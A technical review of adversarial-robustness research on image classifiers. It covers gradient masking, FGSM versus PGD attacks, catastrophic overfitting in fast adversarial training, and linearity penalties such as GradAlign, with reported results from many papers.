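In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately made gradients useless with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. As long as the same values are kept, the network is linear, so it has linear regions just as a ReLU network does. A ReLU network's output is continuous across the boundaries between these regions, because a ReLU's output has already reached zero when it switches off. With k-winners-take-all, a value can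 still be large when it drops out of the top k, so the network's output can jump.

Suppose a layer has two units with values 1.00 and 0.99 and sets the smaller one to zero. The next layer multiplies the first unit by 5 and the second by −5, then adds the results, so the output is 5. If a tiny change to the input raises the second unit to 1.01, the output jumps to −5.05. The gradient before the jump depends only on the first unit, so it doesn't reflect the jump. The formula that gives the change in loss as the step times the average gradient no longer holds, because it leaves out the jumps.

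Xiao and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a convolutional network. They kept the top 10% of values in each layer and let the attacks change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Under the strongest of several attacks, the network with standard training kept 13.1% accuracy, while its ReLU counterpart fell to 0.0%. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%.

Neither result held up. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD for 400 steps on the released networks. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the margin along a random direction, it stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level after a tiny change in the input, then stayed constant again. The gradient was correct on each plateau, but the plateaus were too small for it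 to be useful.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope of the loss over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the attack budget. This method, which they describe as finite-difference, compares loss values and so detects jumps that a gradient misses. After 100 steps along these estimates, the accuracy of the two networks was 0% and 0.16%. Adversarial training had added almost no robustness, presumably because the attack used in training had rarely found the adversarial examples.

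Piecewise linearity, the usual explanation for why FGSM works on ReLU networks, is not enough on its own. The k-winners networks are also piecewise linear, but local gradients fail on them. For the attack to work, neighbouring pieces must also have similar gradients and join without jumps.

### Do the ReLU's kinks mislead the attacker?

ReLU networks are continuous, but their gradients still jump. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested whether this makes the gradient a worse guide. They left the ReLUs in place for the forward pass. For the backward pass, they used the derivative of a smooth approximation called parametric softplus,

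(1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αt))

with α = 10. Its derivative is σ(10t), which rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as t goes from −0.22 to 0.22. The attacker thus uses a gradient that is slightly wrong for the actual network.

A one-step attack was stronger with a smoothed gradient than with the exact one, so the ReLU's kinks do weaken such an attack slightly. Xie and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one signed step from a random starting point and a budget of 4/255. A network with standard training kept 16.9% accuracy when they used the exact gradient and 12.9% when they used the smoothed one. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 48.7% and 48.0%.

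They then used the smoothed derivative during adversarial training, which uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks on original images and under a 200-step PGD attack.

| Where training used the smoothed derivative | Original images | PGD-200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
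| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better attacks explain some of the gain, but most of it came from the weight updates, which are unrelated to how well a gradient guides an attacker.

Replacing the ReLUs in the forward pass as well as the backward pass raised robust accuracy further, to 38.7% with parametric softplus and 42.3% with SiLU. Xie and colleagues also tested whether the kink matters, using the ELU, an activation function that is exponential for negative inputs. The ELU is smooth when its parameter is 1 and has a larger kink as the parameter grows. Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 cut robust accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, while a version that stays smooth at every setting lost at most 0.5 points.

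Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation doesn't always improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, softplus improved robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did clearly worse than the ReLU, even on the training images. More smoothness isn't always better either. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests an adjustable activation function and reports the best results when its second derivative peaks between 4 and 10. At a peak of 7, robust accuracy reached 54.79%, against 51.69% for GELU, whose second derivative never exceeds 1. The ReLU also did worse than the adjustable function. All these figures measure how well networks withstand attacks after adversarial training, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of a single gradient.

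### Skipping ReLUs in the backward pass

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, went further and left some ReLUs out of the backward pass. In a network with two hidden layers, omitting the later ReLUs replaces W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ with W₃ W₂ D₁ W₁. Inactive units in the later layer then contribute to the gradient as if they were active. The forward pass stays the same, so the network's predictions do too. For networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, they also rescaled the gradient so that the part passing through the layers with omitted ReLUs doesn't outweigh the part passing through the skip connection.

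They mainly wanted to fool networks that the attacker has no access to. They computed attacks on a source network and tried them on five others, using 5,000 images that all the target networks classified correctly. These are the success rates for one signed step with ε = 0.03.

| Source network | Gradient | On the source | Average on the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Exact | 66.68% | 35.63% |
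| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | ReLUs skipped | 92.50% | 49.15% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Exact | 84.38% | 26.24% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ReLUs skipped | 88.56% | 28.60% |

With many small steps, the gain on other networks was larger. The average rose from 51.53% to 78.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.18% to 46.24% on ImageNet.

Guo and colleagues take this as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer because networks resemble linear models. They also removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19 in both the forward and backward passes. At first this made FGSM less effective, because the network's predictions got worse. After some retraining, the more linear network produced attacks that transferred better than the original's, but further retraining reduced the advantage. They call the hypothesis partially verified, which seems right.

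The results on the source networks matter more for FGSM itself. For a small enough step, no direction in the box increases the loss more than the sign of the exact gradient. At ε = 0.03, an inexact gradient beat it by 26 percentage points on VGG-19, so the exact gradient must have described the loss poorly at that distance. Adversarial examples did exist for at least 99.96% of the images, because the repeated attack with exact gradients found them.

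Vardi and colleagues' example of a network that defeats FGSM suggests why skipping ReLUs can help. In that network, leaving out the ReLUs brings the inactive units into the gradient, and a signed step then finds the small perturbation that FGSM misses. Real networks are less extreme, but they also have inactive units that a step of ordinary length switches on.

An inexact gradient can also make an attack much less successful. Guo and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to try to make Inception v3, an ImageNet network, assign images to a chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded on 98.42% of images with the exact gradient and on 4.04% with the gradient that skipped the ReLUs. PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient each time, so it depends less on how well the gradient describes the loss far away and more on whether it is accurate nearby.

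### One step and many steps on transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and mix information between them through attention. They normally use GELUs. If the ReLU's kinks were the main reason that one step misses adversarial examples, FGSM should come much closer to PGD on these networks than on ReLU networks.

The attack doesn't appear to depend on the ReLU. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, kept 24.4% accuracy under FGSM and 1.0% under PGD, a repeated attack, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The paper's own transformers, which process only selected patches, kept 29% to 33% under FGSM and 0.6% to 9.4% under PGD. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with ReLU networks, one step left 33.3% of images correctly classified on VGG-19 and 15.6% on ResNet-50, while repeated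 attacks left almost none. DeiT-S's gap between one-step and repeated attacks is larger than ResNet-50's and smaller than VGG-19's. The datasets and attack settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that GELUs or attention close the gap.

In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took transformers that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet and adapted them to new datasets, using either one-step FGSM or seven-step PGD to generate the training examples. They tested all the networks with PGD-10. At a budget of 8/255, training with FGSM instead of PGD lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 percentage points for Swin-B and 1.85 points for ViT-B/16. At 4/255, the difference for Swin-B was 0.39 points. FGSM took about a quarter as long as PGD.

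Larger budgets widened the difference. Zhao and Bagchi also compared the perturbations and found that, as the budget grew, those from FGSM and PGD pointed in less similar directions and FGSM achieved a smaller share of PGD's increase in loss. We would expect these results if the gradient gradually became less useful along the step.

Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at 8/255, and it ended with almost no accuracy under PGD. The difference from their transformers may not be due to architecture, because the ResNet also lacked the robust starting weights, and they cite other work in which transformers trained from scratch collapsed in the same way. Their experiments on Swin-B alone are better evidence, because the architecture and activation function stay fixed. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 10.0 points lower with FGSM training than with PGD training when they adjusted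 all the weights, but only 3.8 points lower when they adjusted just the last layer.

The training method and the budget therefore clearly affect how much an attacker loses by taking one step instead of many. The activation function has a smaller effect, at least among ordinary choices, of about four points for the smoothed ReLU derivative on ResNet-50. The effect of architecture is harder to isolate, because VGG-19 and ResNet-50 differ considerably even though both use ReLUs, but they were also trained on different datasets. None of these experiments changes only the activation function and compares one step with many. Xie and colleagues came close, but they report their SiLU network's accuracy only for five or more steps, where it falls from 48.7% at five to 42.3% at 200.

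## Why does the attack fail on networks trained against it?

Training a network on FGSM examples can stop the attack from working without making the network robust. The loss surface becomes curved, so the full signed step misses the adversarial examples that remain elsewhere in the box. Such a network classifies most FGSM images correctly but almost none of the images that PGD produces. Researchers have measured this curvature in several ways, but they disagree about what causes it.

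### Early signs

Goodfellow and colleagues trained against FGSM in the paper that introduced it. They averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version. On MNIST, this reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, perturbations computed on the original network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should do better than one that uses another network's, but here it did slightly worse. In hindsight, this was an early hint that the adversarially trained network's gradient had become a poorer guide for the attack.

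Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended this training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used a variant of FGSM that takes one signed step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, training raised an Inception v3 network's accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%. Training made almost no difference against the repeated form of the attack, under which accuracy was 1.5% with training and 0.7% without it.

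Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained and tested with FGSM classified the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones, an effect they called "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and they believed its single step changes the image so simply and predictably that a network can learn to read the label from the change. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps. They re-examined the MNIST network from the original FGSM paper and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused many more errors than that.

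*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct label. It suggests instead that leaking occurs because a step along the gradient can lower the loss after one-step training. The first explanation could still hold, because if an attack uses the network's own prediction in place of the label, that prediction is usually correct, and the perturbation can carry the same information.

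Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD and did poorly even on clean images. With a smaller budget, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produced similar adversarial examples, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train with.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a flexible network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can be robust throughout the box, so that no allowed change raises the loss much, or its loss can be so far from linear that FGSM returns a weak perturbation. They call the second solution a "degenerate global minimum" because the training loss is as low as it can be even though the network is not robust.

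Suppose the loss along the attack step is

J(s) = 0.1 + 4s − 4s²

where s is the fraction of the step completed. At the clean image, the loss is 0.1 and its slope is 4, so the linear estimate for the end of the step is 4.1. The actual loss there is 0.1, the same as at the start. Halfway along, it is 1.1, which in a two-class network means that the correct class has a probability of only 0.33. A step of half the length therefore fools the network, and the full step does not. FGSM training never computes the loss at the halfway point, so the hump does not add to the training loss.

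The attack can fail because of how training updates the weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues observed, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the update doesn't account for how the attack will change with the new weights. It treats the perturbed image as a fixed training example and lowers the loss there. This may lower the loss across the whole box, or only near that one corner, in which case the loss surface becomes curved. PGD training is less prone to this problem because PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss inside the box.

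*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training can instead make the loss much less curved around the data, and that simple attacks then do about as well as complex ones. Those networks were closer to the first solution.

Adversarial training weakened the one-step attack on Kurakin's ImageNet network, but adversarial examples still existed. Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after one step with the loss after a repeated attack. One step achieved 19% of the repeated attack's loss on an Inception v3 network with standard training, and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The gradient vanished in the saturated sigmoid networks, but here it was longer on average than in the standard network (0.17 compared with 0.10) and pointed in a less useful direction. Both cases are examples of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer helps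 find adversarial examples that exist.

Adding a random step before the gradient step undid much of the apparent robustness. The modified attack moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the other half for a step along the gradient's sign. The table gives error rates on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

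| Attack | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One signed step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then signed step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two signed steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the adversarially trained network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient, so the gradient at the original image was misleading.

Label leaking alone cannot explain these results. If the network had only learned to recognise the perturbations computed on it, they would still have fooled other networks as often as before. Tramèr and colleagues found that these perturbations had become weaker against other networks too. A standard Inception v3 had an error rate of 43.8% under perturbations computed on a standard Inception v4, but only 36.4% under those computed on the adversarially trained network.

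One remedy is to take some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, since training cannot distort the gradients of a network it does not update. This reduced the error rate under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to 33.4% for one version of Inception v3. But an attacker who had the network's own gradients could still fool it about as often as before by starting with a random step or taking several steps.

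### Catastrophic overfitting

For several years, most researchers considered FGSM too weak to train with. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training could work if each attack started from a random point in the box. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
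| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training with seven-step PGD on a similarly fast schedule gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

In the two runs that ended at zero, accuracy under PGD had suddenly dropped to zero during training, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this "catastrophic overfitting". By checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping training when it fell, they recovered networks with 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD.

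They suggest that the training examples need to cover the whole box of allowed changes. An attack that starts from the original image moves every pixel by exactly 8/255, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A step of 16/255 has the same effect from any starting point in the box, because clipping leaves every pixel at the edge of its range. With a step of 10/255 from a random point, about three eighths of the pixels end up inside their range. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a related problem when they trained with a fixed ε. Their networks became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new value at random for each image.

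The kind of random start matters too. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on their random-start attack correctly classified more than 90% of images perturbed by that attack, but only 18.0% of those perturbed by 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues point out that the random-start attack either leaves each pixel unchanged or moves it to the edge of its allowed range.

A random start may delay the collapse rather than prevent it. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used the recommended step of 10/255 but trained for longer, with a different learning-rate schedule, and the network eventually collapsed. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented this.

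### One collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and measured PGD-10 accuracy once per epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy fell without warning from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. To examine the collapse more closely, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches (a batch is the group of images used for one weight update). Most of the collapse happened between two consecutive checkpoints.

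| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Before the collapse, a single signed gradient step pointed in roughly the same direction as the PGD perturbation, but afterwards the two were perpendicular. Clean accuracy rose because the training attack had become almost harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

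The gradient became unreliable before robustness disappeared. Measured every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only afterward. We would expect this order if the bending of the loss surface causes the loss of robustness.

Images became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the images that had been robust became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to start with smaller margins (median 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others). A second, independently trained network became vulnerable on the same images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). The collapse therefore affects the whole network but appears first on the images closest to a decision boundary.

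An iterative attack can fail to reveal the collapse if it takes too few steps. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, higher than the clean accuracy at the checkpoint just after the collapse, while ten-step PGD fooled the network on most images. Each of the three steps was 2/255 long, so the attack could change a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value, and it relied on the same distorted gradients that had made FGSM fail.

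### Did training reward the collapse?

Pan argues that the training loss does not fall when the network collapses, although it should if bending the loss surface lowered that loss. In Pan's account, the weights drift in directions that greatly affect robustness but hardly affect the training loss. The training gradient is close to zero in those directions, so training does not correct the drift.

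Pan compared the network's current weights with a running average of them. After each batch, the new average was 0.9995 times the old one plus 0.0005 times the current weights. Pan took 12 pairs of averaged and current weights from around the collapse and moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% on every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, mostly in the second half of the line. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the averaged weights.

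This is evidence against the idea that a falling loss drives the collapse, but it is indirect because it compares the current weights with their average rather than with the weights before the collapse. Averaging the weights itself improves networks. In the benchmark that Pan uses, adding it to PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%. So the training loss of the current weights could have fallen during the collapse and still been no lower than the loss of the averaged weights.

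A 7.5% change in loss may also be larger than it sounds. Pan's networks were trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which normally sets the target probability to 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. The cross-entropy then cannot fall below 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, a 7.5% change is about an eighth to a fifth of the range between perfect predictions and guessing.

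The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. This is partly because the average changes slowly, moving only about 5% of the way towards a new set of weights after 100 batches. But this delay is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in seven of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the average never collapsed during the 100 epochs of training. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did.

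Pan's explanation is that the drift is random and largely cancels out in the average. This assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, which is false for plain FGSM training, the kind Pan used to study the collapse. Pan reports that the drift there has a consistent direction and gradually shifts the average.

The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. With plain FGSM training, the reset gave only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as simply keeping the averaged weights. Pan therefore combined the reset with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed and ended with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the reset, none of four collapsed, and accuracy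 averaged 50.45%, almost the same as PGD training with averaged weights.

The reset triggered in only one of those four runs, so they provide little evidence of how often it works. Timing was critical in that run. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the reset came one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch just before the collapse worked nearly as well as the eight-point rule, which suggests that the network recovers because of the averaged weights and that the threshold matters only for timing.

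### Curvature along the attack's own line

Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network trained with ε = 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other values of ε. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. With negative values, which move the image against the gradient, accuracy was high at −2/255 and low at −6/255.

On a linear two-class network, accuracy could only fall as ε increased, and moving against the gradient could never cause an error. The loss of the collapsed network must therefore curve along the line that FGSM follows. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network withstands only particular step lengths. The curve resembles the hump in the earlier example, but errors appear after about a quarter of the step. It could also explain label leaking without assuming that the perturbation reveals the label. If the loss is lower at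 the end of the step than at the clean image, the attack corrects some of the network's mistakes.

PertAlign, their cosine measure of how far the gradient turns over an attack step, also gives warning of the collapse. It requires almost no extra computation, because FGSM training already computes the gradient at the start of the step to build the attack, and extending the weight update's backward pass to the input gives the gradient at the end. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Pan's cosine gave a longer warning in different runs, but computing it requires running PGD.

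The same two gradients can be used to estimate how long the step should be. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. The slope of the loss along the step is p·g, or ‖g‖₁, at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero, and the loss reaches its maximum, at

α* = α / (1 − r), with r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

When r is 0, the loss peaks exactly at the end of the step. When r is 1 or more, the slope has not decreased, so the attack should use the longest step allowed. In the hump example, the slope goes from 4 to −4, so r is −1 and the formula gives a step half as long, which lands on the top of the hump.

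The training method, SORA, uses a simplified version of this formula. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and limits the step to twice the budget. It estimates r from a moving average over previous batches, so it needs no extra gradients. At ε = 8/255, the step is shorter than the limit when r is below about 0.68. SORA then draws a separate random step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

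The adaptive step made little difference on CIFAR-10, where SORA used the maximum step after the first few batches. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. There, SORA kept adjusting the step and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.42% for plain FGSM training and 1.90% for N-FGSM, a method that adds more random noise.

Teymourian and colleagues also tested SORA with parts removed. On PathMNIST, the full method had 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10. Removing the adaptive step lowered this to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes for individual pixels lowered it only to 45.35%. This fits poorly with their argument that too little variety in the perturbations causes the collapse, although SORA's random starting points may already provide enough variety. The results fit better with the simpler idea that training should use points where the loss is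 high, which a full-length step misses when the loss surface is curved.

### Is the perturbation a backdoor trigger?

A backdoor attack adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of a neural network's training images so that the network learns to associate the pattern with a chosen class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that FGSM training can accidentally have a similar effect. FGSM perturbations depend on the correct label, so those for one class may share a pattern. The network can then learn to recognise the class from this pattern, through a separate pathway from the one it uses for the image itself. This extends Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking to the whole collapse.

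The main test used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 16/255, twice Pan's. A ResNet-18 trained with random-start FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10. Zhao and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that favors perturbations that differ from the average for their class. A network trained with this term did not collapse and ended with 33.99%. They take this to confirm that the shared patterns exist and cause the collapse. But the term also makes the perturbations more varied. If the problem is that they cover too little of the box, this should help whether or not they contain a trigger.

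Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations formed distinct groups for the different classes before the collapse, but that these groups overlapped completely afterwards. They interpret the overlap as a sign that the separate pathway has taken over the gradient. Yet one would expect perturbations that identified the class to become easier to tell apart. Their explanation, at least for one of the two training methods they studied, is that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

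They also treated collapsed networks with methods for removing backdoors. One epoch on clean images restored stable training, but the collapse tended to return when FGSM training continued. Its return is compatible with the other accounts too, since the conditions that caused the first collapse were still present.

The backdoor and drift accounts lead to different predictions about the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain weights that are unusually large or small for their layer, and suggest that these make up most of the separate pathway. Penalising such outliers during training prevented the collapse and gave 36.21% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan tried to locate the damage by taking the blocks of weights that had changed most and restoring their values from before the collapse. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse,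 so the harmful changes were spread widely through the network. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because outliers could be scattered across many blocks, and a network may collapse differently at 16/255 than at 8/255.

The accounts also differ on the training loss. The backdoor account, like the incentive account, predicts that it falls at the collapse, because learning to detect a trigger should lower the loss on FGSM images. Pan's flat loss curves count against both accounts, though the same doubts about comparing current weights with averaged ones apply. A better test would be to measure the loss of the current weights on the same images immediately before and after the collapse.

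Step length does not clearly separate the accounts, because a trigger that the network recognises only near full strength would also make accuracy fall at 2/255 and recover at 6/255. The transfer results are more informative. One network's learning to recognise a trigger should not make the perturbation less harmful to other networks, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it did become less harmful to them. So at least in their ImageNet network, the gradient itself had become a worse guide for the attack, whatever else the network had learned to recognise.

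Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that after the collapse a network also relies less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their score for this reliance fell to 2.1 in a collapsed network, compared with 9.0 at the end of ordinary PGD training and 25.6 at its most robust point. They consider the loss of these features an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but they compared networks from before and after it, so the loss could equally be a consequence.

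Swapping perturbations between images would test the backdoor account more directly. For example, one could compute the FGSM perturbation for a picture of a cat on a collapsed network and add it to a picture of a truck. If the perturbation carries a trigger for its class, the network should become more likely to predict "cat". If the loss surface has instead bent around each image separately, the cat's perturbation should have no such consistent effect.

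## Does making the loss more linear make the attack reliable again?

Making the loss more linear mostly makes the attack reliable again. If FGSM training collapses because the loss becomes curved inside the box, a training penalty on that curvature should prevent the collapse. With such a penalty, FGSM training keeps much of the robustness of PGD training, even at perturbation sizes where it would otherwise end with none. But other methods avoid the collapse without a linearity penalty.

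### What a random start does

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps FGSM training because the training examples then cover the whole box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this in PGD training by moving every pixel of each PGD example to the edge of its allowed range, so the network never trained on smaller changes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Strong perturbations therefore matter more than varied ones, which also counts against Teymourian and colleagues' argument that too little variety causes the collapse.

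Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. After a random start, a signed step of size α and clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start and the recommended step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square perturbation per input coordinate is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. With a step of 2ε it is ε, so the random start doesn't shorten the perturbation, and Wong and colleagues' network collapsed with that step. FGSM works better with shorter perturbations because the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances.

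If length is what matters, a shorter step should work without any randomness, and it did. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. All three runs used early stopping, which keeps the weights from before any collapse. But a random start raised the largest budget at which training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

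### A collapse caused by one filter

To follow the loss of linearity during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment,

cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η))

where η is a random point in the box. Like PertAlign, it equals 1 if the gradient keeps its direction. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, as accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero.

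The same thing happened in a tiny network with one convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters, a ReLU and a linear output layer. With a budget of 10/255, it collapsed around the sixth epoch. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and amplifies noise by subtracting a pixel's neighbours from the pixel itself. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

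On a clean image, the filter's output was negative in most places, so most of its ReLUs were inactive. A little random noise made nearly half of them active. Suppose a network has only this filter, applies it to separate patches of the image, and gives every patch an output weight of the same size. The alignment is then

(patches active at both points) / √(patches active at x × patches active at x + η)

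If 2 patches out of 100 are active on the clean image and 50 are active after adding noise, the alignment is at most 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. In the random networks of the earlier theory, a short step switches less than 1% of the units, so the gradient hardly changes. In this example, the newly active units greatly outnumber the old ones, and they determine the new gradient.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a sufficiently wide random network of this type starts training with an alignment of at least 0.5, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse, so they used a penalty on the whole network.

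### Rewarding agreement between two gradients

Their penalty, GradAlign, adds to the FGSM training loss the term

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η))]

where λ sets its strength. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, without early stopping. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | FGSM | FGSM, random start | FGSM with GradAlign | PGD-10 training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
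| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02% | 45.10% | 47.58% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 28.88% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04% | 0.00% | 42.08% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 24.04% | 38.32% |

Training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, though accuracy at that perturbation size was only 23% on clean images and 13% under attack. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and adding GradAlign changed robust accuracy by less than one point. We would expect such a small effect if GradAlign works by preventing collapse.

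The result is good evidence that the collapse depends on the gradient changing direction, because GradAlign ignores the gradient's length. GradAlign still trails PGD training by 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 14 on SVHN, so one step with a well-aligned gradient is a somewhat weaker training attack than ten steps.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with GradAlign but without FGSM examples, and the networks did not become much more robust. This makes sense because a two-class linear classifier has perfect gradient alignment, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified 99% of digits under FGSM. Linearity lets one step find the adversarial examples, but the network must still train on them to become robust.

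The GradAlign penalty made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the weight update has to differentiate through a gradient. Two-step PGD needs only one more gradient per update than FGSM, and at 8/255 it did slightly better than GradAlign, with 48.43%. At 16/255, two-step PGD averaged only 9.92% because some runs collapsed, and adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.80%.

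### Penalising the error of the linear estimate

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity by the largest error that the linear estimate makes anywhere in the box:

γ = max over δ of |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ · ∇ₓJ(x)|

For CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10, and accuracy under a strong attack was zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%.

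Their method trains on clean images and adds the penalty

λγ + μ|δ* · ∇ₓJ(x)|

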